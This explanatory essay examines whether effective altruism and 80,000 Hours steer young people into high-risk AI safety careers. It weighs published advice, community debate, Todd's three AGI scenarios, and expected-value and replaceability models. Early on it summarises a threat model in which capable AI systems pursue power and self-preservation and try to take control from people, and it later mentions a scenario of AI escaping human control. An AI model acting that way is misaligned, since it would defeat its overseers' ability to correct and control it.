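# Career choices in AI safety and whether effective altruism pushes young people into high-risk paths

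## Effective altruism, AI safety and what the charge against them claims

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and act on their conclusions through their donations and careers. It grew out of Oxford, where the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can in 2009. The organisation asks people to commit a substantial part of their income to effective charities. In 2011 MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation named after the number of hours in a working life. The organisers chose the movement's name by vote around the end of that year. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, a critical history from December 2023, lists the Alliance for Rational Compassion among the rejected names.

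Much of the movement's moral force comes from a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer, which MacAskill read at 18. Singer argued that anyone walking past a shallow pond ought to save a drowning child even if it ruins their clothes, and that people in rich countries face much the same choice every day, since a modest donation can save a stranger's life abroad. His argument makes what to do with a salary a moral decision, and it extends easily to the choice of job.

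AI safety is research, policy and support work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Most of the concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A person's "timelines" are their estimate of how long until AGI arrives, and "short" timelines mean a few years. A person's "p(doom)" is the probability they put on AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster.

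80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and it gives its reasons in *Loss of control*, its current profile of the problem. Companies will probably build very capable systems that pursue long-term goals, because such systems would be enormously useful. Developers cannot reliably control which goals a system develops. Power and self-preservation help with nearly any goal, so a capable enough system may try to take control from people and might succeed. Competition gives companies and governments reasons to continue despite the risk, and few people work on preventing this. 80,000 Hours calls the argument "strong but not decisive".

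Estimates of the danger vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites researchers who reviewed a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. Their probabilities of an existential catastrophe by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Carlsmith's own estimate was 5%, which he later raised to above 10%. The median respondent in Katja Grace's 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. These groups answered different questions, all before the models of 2025 and 2026 existed.

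Even the low figures matter to effective altruists because they compare actions by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the bad outcome is the death of everyone, a 1% chance of it outweighs a great many smaller harms that are certain. This reasoning led much of the movement, which began with malaria nets, to turn to AI. Quillette objects that the reasoning can seem to justify any sacrifice in the present.

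### How the career message changed

80,000 Hours launched by promoting earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. The idea was simple and controversial, journalists loved it, and it stuck in people's minds more than MacAskill wanted. In 2015 he and three colleagues at 80,000 Hours each estimated what share of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. Their answers were 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%. He wrote that most people should go into things like politics, research, entrepreneurship or direct work, which means working on a problem oneself rather than funding others who do. He said he regretted how he had presented earning to give in the early days.

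In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), another co-founder, Benjamin Todd, made the economic argument for the change. He defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if adding one paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than donating that worker's salary. AI safety was one of his examples. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for safety research, the foundation Open Philanthropy had added $1 million to cover the remaining good proposals, and other rich donors were waiting to give. But few people had the skills or the interest to do the research, and training took years.

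Todd's definition refers to a *type* of talent, but many readers took it to mean that the movement was short of talented people in general. In November 2018, 80,000 Hours tried to correct this in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, explaining that problems lack people with specific skills and admitting that the confusion was "partly our fault".

Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, gave an early warning in *The career and the community* (2019). He called "talent-constrained" "a very misleading phrase" and wrote that talented people, particularly recent graduates, had been unable to find jobs at EA organisations and had become disillusioned. He didn't say how many, and he acknowledged that many of the post's claims were unsubstantiated.

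Beyond the wording, Ngo argued that the people who hand out money and advice in the movement also do direct work at its organisations, so young members admire that work and want to stay in that circle. He added that each organisation has a reason to encourage as many applicants as it can, and that the applications make the jobs look like an obviously good idea while the rejections make them more prestigious. While looking for work, Ngo had believed that getting into AI safety would be easy. He could not recall an 80,000 Hours article that said so, and had picked up the belief mostly from the students around him. If his experience is typical, checking an organisation's articles for accuracy will miss much of what its readers come to believe.

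Ngo wanted most new graduates to spend their first few years, perhaps longer, building career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make later jobs easier to get and do. 80,000 Hours had been moving away from that advice. Its guide had praised career capital, and some keen readers had fixed on consulting and software as a result. 80,000 Hours judged at the end of 2017, in a review reproduced in *Our mistakes*, that most people should enter one of its priority paths directly, or perhaps go to graduate school.

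Readers also came to think 80,000 Hours cared more about AI than it did. When a staff member polled several highly engaged effective altruists in early 2020, they thought the organisation valued AI careers, relative to its other long-term priorities, two to five times as highly as its staff did. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and 80,000 Hours had to disown FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, whom it had presented as a good example of earning to give. The organisation kept giving AI a larger share of its message, and in 2025 it rebuilt its strategy around AI.

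### Who works in AI safety now

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. One 2025 count came to 1,100, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. It covered only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, and 80,000 Hours now estimates the true number at a few thousand. That is still about the size of the Nature Conservancy, a large environmental charity.

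Technical researchers test AI systems for dangerous abilities, study how the systems work inside, and design safer training methods. Policy staff draft standards and laws or advise the people who do. Operations staff handle hiring, money and events. Field-builders recruit, train and place people in the other roles through courses, campus groups and fellowships. Fellowships are paid training placements that last weeks or months, and they are the usual way into research. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others will train in 2026. That is a large intake for a field of a few thousand people, and far more apply than get places.

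Many of these people do not call themselves effective altruists, or no longer do. MacAskill wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that AI safety had become its own field with its own institutions, that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on campuses, and that some people now saw EA as a "legacy movement". But he also quoted a colleague's long list of leading figures in AI safety who are "at the very least EA-adjacent". The field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also has close ties to EA.

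The effective altruism movement has no clear boundary. A student can join an AI safety club without hearing the term and still get a reading list, a fellowship and a first salary from people who got their start in the movement. A charge that covered only people who accept the label would leave out much of the recruiting.

### Four claims in one charge

Critics say that talk of catastrophe leads young people to leave university, give up secure jobs and neglect their own lives. That charge combines four claims:

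1. The messages from effective altruists and AI safety organisations are alarming and urgent.
2. These messages change what people decide.
3. The resulting choices are high-risk for the person who makes them.
4. The people affected are too young, or too poorly informed, to have chosen freely.

The full charge needs all four, and any one of them could fail while the others stand.

Alarm is the easiest part of the charge to find evidence for. In May 2026 Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with Todd about his new book on careers, wrote that some leading AI researchers see a 60% chance that AI will begin automating AI research by the end of 2028. If they are right, she wrote, the window for influencing the future "could be closing fast". Quillette criticizes stronger claims, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 warning that superhuman AI, built under anything like present conditions,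 would most likely kill everyone on Earth. The magazine argues that fanaticism is "practically obligatory" for people who have decided that their job is to save humanity, but its main complaint is about money that could have gone to global health. If AGI is dangerous and a few years off, even an accurate account of it will frighten people.

Influence is harder to establish because it depends on what people would have done otherwise. Effective altruists use the term "counterfactual impact" for the difference a person or project makes compared with what would have happened anyway. Organisations that raise money by changing careers and critics who blame them for those changes both benefit from high estimates of this impact. 80,000 Hours reports that when Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a specific field-building project among the most important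 factors in choosing their path.

Such answers deserve some suspicion. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the same funder, questioned some of the people 80,000 Hours counted among its top successes in more detail about what they would have done without it. Some said it had played a significantly smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that 80,000 Hours' 2018 evaluation had overstated its impact by a factor of two for the career changes it tracked. 80,000 Hours said that being too credulous about this was the most important mistake it found in 2019.

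In this charge, a high-risk path is a choice with a substantial chance of leaving the person worse off in income, credentials, health or relationships than a readily available alternative would. This differs from the risk that the work achieves nothing. A well-paid researcher may spend three years on an idea that fails and then easily find another job. An organiser who left a degree to run a training programme may do a lot of good and then find that employers elsewhere don't know how to judge the experience; 80,000 Hours concedes that field-building offers relatively weak career capital outside AI safety. The two risks are easy to confuse when effective altruists write about careers. 80,000 Hours lists several ways in which field-building can backfire, all of which concern the good people do rather than how their own lives turn out: people might take up less useful work, do good work badly,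 or lose interest in the field.

The people choosing these careers are mostly adults, and defenders of the movement put great weight on their freedom to choose. But adults can decide on bad information, and their advisers' information has sometimes been poor. Early in 2018, leading people in AI safety told 80,000 Hours that would-be researchers should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours later settled on the top ten, without much confidence. By then, some of the people it had advised in 2017 were following its earlier recommendation, although it thought their studies left them with good back-up options.

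No single kind of evidence can test all four claims. Published advice shows how alarming the messages are and what warnings come with them, but little about what readers took away. Theoretical argument can establish when, and for whom, a career gamble makes sense, but not that anyone has taken one. Surveys record people's ages and what they believe influenced them, but they have the problem Cotra ran into and seldom reach people who tried the field and left. Experiments are better for measuring influence because researchers randomly assign who sees which message, but they usually measure beliefs or intentions soon afterwards rather than later career decisions. Admissions and hiring records give the odds of getting in, which are a large part of the personal risk, but don't show motive. Individual cases prove that something happens and can show what the person knew at the time, but they don't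 show how common it is, and the dramatic ones get the press coverage. Mental health data help show whether these choices hurt people, though a field about catastrophe may well attract people who are already anxious.

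## What career advisers and prominent writers tell people to do

80,000 Hours had long put AI first while still advising people on many other problems. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours and its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. They gave three main reasons. AGI by 2030 now looked plausible to them, much sooner than most of the staff would have guessed five years earlier. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms for AGI, so there was still time to influence them. And 80,000 Hours had a chance to help more people act before those laws and norms were settled.

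Some programmes, such as one-on-one advising, barely changed, since advisers had already favoured people interested in AI for years. The podcast changed a good deal. Luisa Rodriguez, one of its hosts, said that about 12 of the 38 main episodes in 2024 had focused on AI, and that the team expected about 80% to do so over the next two years. 80,000 Hours also stopped writing new articles on subjects unrelated to AGI and planned "little to no investigation" of careers in other areas. The job board kept listing work in global health and animal welfare, but with a higher bar. Old articles stayed online but were less prominent. New visitors to the website would still start with the general career guide, at least for a while.

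The announcement called AGI by 2030 "far from guaranteed", acknowledged "taking a bet", and said that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI. It also gave readers four things to consider about their own careers: whether they were acting in line with their best guess about timelines, whether to aim for results sooner, applying to speak to an adviser, and their personal situation and fit. None of this is advice to leave a degree, but a student who expects AGI in 2029 and takes the first item seriously has a reason to consider it.

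### The argument over the change

Many of the people who replied were sad to lose a general adviser. One commenter, Rockwell, wrote that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a trusted service for people with many different concerns, and that newer, smaller projects could not soon replace it. Rockwell wanted a separate organisation for AGI. Cody Fenwick answered for 80,000 Hours that the staff had considered a separate website and might still build one, but that their existing site did not convey the urgency they felt and they wanted to be open about that urgency.

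Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago, said the group had always encouraged students finishing its introductory course to sign up for a call with 80,000 Hours. The organisers were already uncomfortable with this, because they presented the calls as good for every kind of altruistic career while knowing that the advice leaned towards AI. He said they would now probably stop. Nick Laing, another critic, said that sending students there had come to feel like "a bit of a bait and switch". The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda disagreed. He said that if 80,000 Hours had strong opinions about where its advice led, it was far better to say so and let people decide.

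Nanda seems right about honesty, which matters for the charge that young people don't choose freely. A first-year student who books a call with an organisation that openly recruits for AI work knows more about the advice on offer than one who expects it to be neutral. But being open about recruiting doesn't settle how hard an adviser should push. A commenter called Jason described a range from client-centred counselling to recruiting for a cause, and thought 80,000 Hours had moved towards recruiting. He added that it had never been a neutral counsellor and that people didn't go there for help with careers such as opera singing. Students who want broader advice can still go to Probably Good, or to Animal Advocacy Careers if they care most about animals. Both are much smaller than 80,000 Hours, which named them in the announcement.

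Some people also objected to how the organisation had decided. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, accepted that a private body doesn't have to hold a vote, but found it odd that a small staff had made a choice likely to change the whole movement, based on a view of AGI that he suspected most members didn't share. Jason would have liked more notice. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours, replied to another critic that the organisation had been talking about the change for more than a year. Her reply addresses the suspicion of haste, but doesn't show that the organisation consulted the movement.

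Geoffrey Miller thought 80,000 Hours' new strategy was far too mild, though others thought it went too far. He argued that there was no credible way to build AGI safely in the time available, and that 80,000 Hours had already done harm by encouraging bright young people to join AI companies in the hope of improving them from within. He wrote that it should campaign to stop AGI. Arden Koehler, who led the website, replied that she and her colleagues were much less pessimistic about AGI and more pessimistic about persuading the whole world to stop. A cautious career can look reckless to someone with different beliefs about AI. A salaried research job at a large AI company is fairly safe for the employee, but it is the job Miller most wanted people to avoid.

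David Mathers objected to the announcement's use of a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, as support for AGI by 2030. He pointed out that a system could meet the question's criteria by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person in conversation. It would not have to do a job over days or weeks. Bowerman agreed that the question was "a mediocre proxy" and said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. His internal strategy document had a footnote defining AGI and another explaining how the Metaculus question fell short of that definition, but he had cut both from the public version for brevity.

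Håkon Harnes asked whether 80,000 Hours had weighed the damage to its reputation if AI levelled off at an impressive but not transformative stage. Koehler accepted that this damage might occur. She said the organisation planned to tell readers that AGI might not come quickly, and that anyone whose route to impact depends on fast progress is making a bet they might lose. The warning is fair, but it is about the good a person's work will do, not their income or qualifications.

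80,000 Hours set "a reasonably high threshold" for changing its strategy, but did not commit to reversing it at any particular date or forecast. It said it was planning to identify the signs that would show the strategy had gone wrong. An anonymous commenter asked when it would do this and whether it would publish the list. Its timelines have since moved. Until January 2026, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, as published on the organisation's website, referred to AGI "by 2030"; it now refers to "within the next decade". In a footnote, 80,000 Hours explains that it thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and that it gives each period a probability below 50%. The strategy has not changed, and the organisation is still "planning to identify" the signs of failure.

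A few extra years may not matter much to an organisation that would work on AI either way, but they give a 19-year-old time to finish a degree.

### Todd's advice in 2026

Benjamin Todd's 2026 career guide, *80,000 Hours*, shares its name with the organisation. Qureshi opened their May interview with a joke people were making that "8,000 Hours" would be a better name, since the next few years might matter so much. Todd agrees that they might, but in the 80,000 Hours interview he described three possible futures and declined to plan for only one.

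In Todd's first scenario, the people at the leading AI companies are right, and AI can do AI research by itself within a couple of years. AI systems then speed up their own improvement, and AGI follows around 2030 or even in 2028. In the second, the same process is slowed by weaker growth in computing power and other bottlenecks, and automated research arrives in the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop producing gains, further scaling costs too much, and progress stalls, perhaps for several decades. Todd didn't give his own probabilities for the three scenarios, though he told listeners that the likelihood of each was the most important thing for them to consider.

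Todd concluded that most people should plan for AGI to arrive somewhat later than the shortest forecasts, and "shouldn't just think it's three years or nothing". Some people argue that everyone should act as if AGI is coming soon, because the world would then be least prepared and each person's help would count for most. Todd replied that most people can do more if AGI comes a little later. He guessed that someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government post could help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. It may therefore be better to gamble on having time to become useful, despite the chance of being too late.

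Todd also said that younger people should generally lean towards the middle future, while established people, who have less to gain from further preparation, could concentrate on the short one. This is nearly the opposite of what critics accuse the movement of telling people. It leaves the bet on imminent AGI to those who are more likely to have savings and a profession to return to, and gives young people a reason to keep studying. Todd used the example of a student who has just started college and fears AGI will arrive before graduation to explain why such a person should look beyond the shortest timeline. He did not suggest dropping out at any point in the interview.

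Still, the interview also has a long section on changing careers quickly. Todd described a "standard playbook" that some people have used to move into AI safety within months:

1. Take a crash course in the field, for example with 80,000 Hours' reading list or a course from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation.
2. Choose a broad kind of work and some organisations that do it.
3. Talk to as many people there as possible, and ask what would put you in the best position for a job in three months.
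4. Apply for many jobs and fellowships.
5. In any spare time, make something to show employers, such as a piece of software or a series of blog posts.
6. Reassess.

He said this was not easy and many of the jobs were very competitive. He suggested that anyone who got no offers could spend a year or two learning a useful skill in a start-up, in government or on another cause, or could stay in their current job and help from there.

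Most of this advice requires little sacrifice, since a person can take a course, write to strangers and apply for jobs without resigning from anything. The playbook's risk depends on whether a reader resigns before finding a new job, and on how long they keep applying without an income. Todd gave no figure for how many people try the playbook and fail. His main example of a successful change, Jess Whittlestone, went from philosophy at Oxford through evidence-based policy to running the AI policy team at a leading British think tank. Advisers hear more from people like her than from those who gave up.

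Todd's advice is least cautious on personal security. Qureshi asked whether people should choose work that will be hard to automate, such as nursing or a manual trade, over research that AI might soon take over. Todd doubted that it was very important, even selfishly, to find a job that would still be safe in 40 years. He argued that the job won't matter if AI has caused a catastrophe by then, and that otherwise society will probably be 100 or 1,000 times richer and will meet everyone's material needs. This leaves out the third future he describes, a stall that lasts for decades. Automation would then be less of a worry, but people would still have to pay rent, and someone who had spent their twenties preparing for AGI would have to live on whatever qualifications and savings they had.

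Elsewhere he gave quite conventional advice about jobs. He saw little sense in telling a student to become a plumber if they could go into consulting, since consulting still pays much more. He thought AI had strengthened the case for a trade only for someone already torn between a trade and college.

### What readers find on the careers pages

80,000 Hours summarizes this advice in the introduction to its AI career guide, *Why AGI could be here soon*. It advises readers who can't get a job right away to work out the minimum additional skills, connections and credentials they need, and then get them. It says people at the start of their careers might be able to take an entry-level job or a fellowship immediately, and otherwise should spend one to three years building whichever useful skill set suits them best. It suggests that people who can't change career now donate, help others think clearly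 about AI, or prepare to move later.

The word "minimum" would worry a parent, because the advice is to acquire just enough to get into one field rather than the general career capital that 80,000 Hours once praised. One to three years is long enough for a master's degree or a first job, but not for most doctorates. A student halfway through a bachelor's degree also has to decide whether "the start of your career" means now or after graduation. But the fallback is to build skills for up to three years, which is an ordinary thing for a young person to do and not especially risky.

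In SuperDataScience's podcast interview *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era*, Todd explained that his book asks readers to write down a plan A, a plan B and a plan Z, which is what they will do if everything goes wrong. A reader who does the exercise properly has to think about money and housing before taking a gamble. The organisation's advisers also suggest applying for some safer jobs outside AI safety, and they warn people about burnout and the strain of rejection. Todd's advice about fear was to admit that the situation is frightening, not dwell on it, and find something to do. He said he felt less stressed when he was doing his part. This advice may well help people who find something to do, but it could make repeated rejections harder to bear.

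Despite the talk of AGI, the recommended careers extend beyond AI. In September 2026 the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed nine career paths focused on AI and eight others, including journalism, nuclear security, electoral politics and, still, earning to give. Global health, factory farming and climate change remained on the list of core problems. Todd told Qureshi that AI organisations also need managers, accountants, lawyers and people who can write. Someone with ten years in one of those jobs takes a smaller risk by moving into AI safety than a student who hopes to become a researcher, because they can easily use their skills elsewhere if the job disappears.

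In the 80,000 Hours and Bowerman discussion, Koehler said that older people, who had been less drawn to the earlier material, might respond better to urgency, and she hoped the new strategy would reach more of them. So 80,000 Hours was not directing its warnings only at students, though this doesn't show who responded.

### Bolder and more cautious writers

Others in the movement have pushed harder. *Longtermists should work on AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post subtitled "There is no AI neutral", is addressed to people who think improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do. It argues that most of them should work on AI if they want to put impact above everything else, and that those who choose other work for personal reasons shouldn't persuade themselves that it does as much good. But it also concedes that most people value things besides impact and that a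 big career change "can be extremely costly".

That concession removes less pressure than it seems to. Readers are free to stay where they are, but only if they admit to choosing something other than the most good. That can be hard to admit for someone whose friendships and self-respect are tied to doing the most good. This isn't coercion, and the argument may be correct, but it makes one choice uncomfortable while leaving the decision entirely to the reader.

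Luke Drago writes about AI and the economy, and his main subject is people losing their economic value, not extinction. The page for *Planning a career in the age of A(G)I*, a public event at which he appeared with Todd, describes his post "Now is the Time for Moonshots" as an argument that college students should pass up the traditional prestigious careers because AI might transform the world. Someone who believes him may turn down a graduate job at a bank because they doubt that the bank will need junior staff for much longer. Critics who say that young people are giving up secure jobs are therefore predicting that those jobs will stay secure, and people can dispute that prediction without fearing a catastrophe.

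The best-known cautious advice comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI in detail and takes the danger of extinction very seriously. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he told readers that a normal life is still worth living and planning for, even for people who think disaster fairly likely. His main reason was that stalled progress, regulation or other obstacles might keep AI from changing everyday life very much, and people have to be able to live with their choices in that world too. He was particularly wary of choices that make sense only if the world ends, such as running up debts with no plan to repay them.

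Mowshowitz's advice is good evidence that a high estimate of the danger need not lead to reckless advice. He and Todd both take catastrophe seriously, and both tell people to prepare for a future in which it doesn't come soon. Todd argues for patience mostly because a better-prepared person will do more good, so his argument would weaken if preparation stopped adding much. Mowshowitz cares about whether the reader's own life stays stable, and that reason applies even if the reader never does anything useful about AI.

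### Video, and a list for everyone else

Since 2025, 80,000 Hours has also tried to reach people who would never look for a career guide. The plans Bowerman announced in April 2025 described the video programme as new and its strategy as unsettled, except that it would focus on making AGI go well. That July, its YouTube channel, AI in Context, released a film about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI may escape human control within a few years. The film drew millions of views. By May 2026, the credits for Todd's interview named six video editors, and the organisation was recruiting more video staff. A film has much less room than a career guide for advice about personal fit, and viewers can easily finish it without learning that its makers give career advice.

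In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (25 November 2026), Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested seven things viewers could do. He wrote that switching to full-time work on AI would be "fantastic" but that most people can't, and he told them to pick one item from the list and start that week. The list begins with telling friends, family and colleagues frankly about one's concerns. He then suggested posting about them on social media, where he believes bot farms are creating a false impression of support for the AI race, followed by writing to, calling and visiting elected representatives.

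Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, he wrote, but the issue isn't yet extremely important to them, and politicians would act if it were. On this view, a nurse or a schoolteacher who talks to relatives and writes to a member of parliament is doing something that the few professionals in the field can't do for them. These actions take an evening or an awkward conversation, and they give worried people an alternative to resigning.

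Wiblin also noted that speaking up about AI risk might lead someone else to take a full-time job in the field, and he suggested that people explain their views in group chats where others see them as credible. A 20-year-old who hears about AI risk from a trusted older cousin gets a sincere warning, but probably won't hear about Todd's three futures and almost certainly won't hear about plan Z.

### The headline and the small print

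People who read all of 80,000 Hours' advice will find a lot of caution in it, but it's less clear how many do. In September 2026, the title the organisation had set for its AI careers page when shared on Twitter was "AGI poses extreme risks", while the title on the page itself was about using a career to reduce them. The host of SuperDataScience opened the episode with Todd by asking what outcome for humanity could be even worse than extinction, and the backup plan came up later in the episode.

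Cautions also tend to disappear when people shorten a text. Bowerman's footnotes on the meaning of AGI were cut from the public announcement for length. Qureshi's written summary of Todd's interview keeps the point that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, and lists the steps of the playbook for changing careers. But it omits Todd's remark that the jobs are very competitive and his advice for people who apply and get no offers. Someone who read only the summary would learn how to try for these jobs but not what to do if they failed, which matters most to people thinking of quitting their current job before they try.

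There is no sign that anyone meant to deceive. Summaries are short, and a podcast needs an opening. But Richard Ngo and the effective altruists polled in 2020 had also come away with a simpler and stronger message than 80,000 Hours had published. Two old examples and a few cut sentences can't show how common this is. Finding out would require asking readers what they remember, ideally a few months later, and comparing that with what they read.

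By 2026 readers were also hearing the headline claim from many other people. Some of the most alarming forecasts in Todd's interview came from inside the industry. The 60% forecast that Qureshi quoted came from Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Todd told 80,000 Hours that he had heard similar expectations from staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had been warning the public for years, and by autumn politicians were too. Two of the three videos that Wiblin suggested readers could send to their friends came from outside 80,000 Hours: an episode of *The Ezra Klein Show* about "sprinting off the AI cliff", and one from the popular science channel Kurzgesagt about AI crossing a "terrifying line".

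This makes the movement's influence much harder to isolate. A student who left university over AI in 2018 very likely got the idea from effective altruists or people close to them, because few others were talking about it. A student who leaves now may have got it from a talk show, a senator or an AI company's employees. Some of those people learned to worry about AI from the movement, so it may still influence the student indirectly, perhaps without the student knowing.

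## The reasoning for and against taking career risks

Advice to take a career risk for other people's sake usually depends on a comparison of expected values. 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* has a simple example. A 10% chance of saving 200 lives saves 20 on average, and a 90% chance of saving 10 saves nine. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible should therefore take the long shot, even though it will probably save nobody. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

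1. Impact is very unequal. In fields such as research and entrepreneurship, the most successful people often produce a large share of all the good.
2. An altruist should care about the total amount of good, and not about whether their own contribution is reliable.
3. So a career with a small chance of an enormous success can be the best choice, even if it usually fails.

Start-up founders' earnings are some evidence of the inequality. 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup* uses figures from the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, who followed thousands of American start-ups that had raised venture capital. The founders' shares ended up worth less than $1 million in two-thirds of the companies and more than $10 million in about one in eight. Those most successful companies produced over 90% of all the founders' gains. The average was $9.2 million per founding team.

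A founder who wants the money for personal spending should value that gamble at less than $9.2 million, because extra spending adds less to a person's life the richer they are. Hall and Woodward calculated that, on standard assumptions about how much people dislike risk, the gamble was worth about as much as a guaranteed $0.9 million. A founder who plans to give the winnings away has much less reason to discount the gamble, because each additional vaccine they fund protects another child. 80,000 Hours concluded that some altruists should take career risks that wouldn't be worthwhile for a selfish person.

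The comparison with start-ups favours risk-taking, though, because the figures leave out founders who never raised venture capital. A survey of AI safety staff would similarly leave out everyone who applied and never got in.

80,000 Hours also limits the argument to impact. It thinks people are right to avoid big gambles with their own money, health and friendships, and advises them to aim for "good enough" there while being ambitious about the good they do. This is sensible, but the two are hard to separate in a career, because the same job provides the impact, the salary and the CV entry, and gambling on one usually means gambling on all three.

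As an invented example, suppose a person would do 1 unit of good in a safe job. On a risky path, the same person would have a 2% chance of doing 100 units and would otherwise do 0.3. The expected value of the risky path is 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 0.3, or about 2.29 units, more than twice that of the safe job. Yet about 98 in 100 people who choose the risky path will do less than a third of the good they would have done in the safe job.

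With these numbers, the risky path is better whenever the chance of success is above 0.7%. But people can misjudge their own chances by more than enough to erase that margin. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which more than 75% of players in the top division of American college basketball expected to turn professional, while only 2% did. If someone's estimated 2% chance of success is too high by the same factor, the true chance is about 0.05% and the expected value of the risky path drops to 0.35. 80,000 Hours still thinks people who want to do good are more often underconfident than overconfident, but it presents this as an impression.

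The blogger Isabel Dahlgren, in *The repugnant conclusion about effective altruism*, starts from the same inequality and gives nearly the opposite advice. Dahlgren recalls the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda saying that his best one or two trainees produced about ten times as much research as the others, who had also come through tough selection. If a few people do most of the good, most people aren't among them, and Dahlgren thinks those people should keep building career capital, be kind, and not give up much for direct work. She guesses that this applies to at least 70% of self-described effective altruists. Dahlgren is right that individual chances vary widely around the 2% average. Someone with good evidence of being outside the top few per cent should use a lower figure, and may find that the safe job is the better choice.

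### Who else would have done the work

In the example so far, a successful person gets credit for all 100 units, but their counterfactual impact is smaller if someone else would have done the job instead. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate called Sophie who saves ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient who saved nine, so Sophie's counterfactual impact is one life a week.

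Now suppose the next-best candidate for the risky path would also have achieved 90% of the big success. The prize falls from 100 to 10, the expected value falls to 0.49, and the safe job is better. The chance of success would have to exceed about 7% to change that. But the result depends heavily on how replaceable people are, and on whether the safe job gets the same treatment:

| What someone else would have achieved | Safe job | Risky path |
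|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2.29 |
| 50% of the big success | 1 | 1.29 |
| 90% of the big success | 1 | 0.49 |
| 90% of every outcome, in both careers | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The last row matters because people often apply the discount only to the career they are arguing against. If the safe job is at another charity with plenty of applicants, its 1 unit should be discounted too, and the long shot comes out ahead again. This discount matters less if the safe job does its good through donations. MacAskill points out that whoever replaced Sophie in a lucrative job would probably donate little, so most of the good from her donations would be lost if she left. He used replaceability as one of his arguments for earning to give, and it remains a reason for a well-paid donor to hesitate before moving into AI safety.

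In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologised for having sometimes used this idea to suggest that a person's direct impact is typically near zero. It argued that an employer may leave a post empty if its first choice declines, that the first choice may be much better than the runner-up, and that the runner-up is free to do something useful elsewhere. Todd's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference* (2012), had already criticised the simple comparison with one replacement, because each person who takes a job leaves another opening, which creates a chain of replacements.

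In the invented example, the chain could make the risky path worth taking. The two careers break even if the prize is worth about 35 units, and being better than the runner-up accounts for 10 of those. The runner-up would have to add the other 25 or so by working somewhere else, so the risky path isn't worth taking if they spend the next year applying for jobs.

It is also hard to believe both that people differ enormously in how much good they do and that the next candidate would do 90% as much. The runner-up probably won't achieve 90 of the 100 units if they come from one person's rare ability, but probably will if they come from the job, so that anyone competent who held an influential post at the right moment would do a lot of good.

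*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, models how much difference a successful applicant makes. When the best applicants are only somewhat better than the rest (a "light-tailed" distribution of talent), a successful applicant displaces someone almost as good. In the light-tailed version of the model, the difference they make stays at about the average applicant's impact, however many people apply. When a few applicants are vastly better than everyone else (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), the expected difference grows with the number of applicants, because beating thousands of people is evidence of being one of those few. Nobody has measured which distribution fits AI safety, so people deciding whether to resign, and those advising them, lack one of the most important numbers for that decision.

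### Leaving university because AGI might be near

Timelines add a second gamble. Take a student who could leave university now to work on AI safety, or finish the degree first. Let q be the probability that AGI comes soon, meaning too soon for someone who finishes the degree to be much use. Let G be how much better leaving turns out than staying if AGI does come soon, and L how much worse it turns out if AGI doesn't. Leaving pays only when

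q × G > (1 − q) × L.

At q = 30%, the gain has to be more than 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33, times the loss. At 10% it has to be more than nine times the loss, and at 50% it only has to be larger than the loss.

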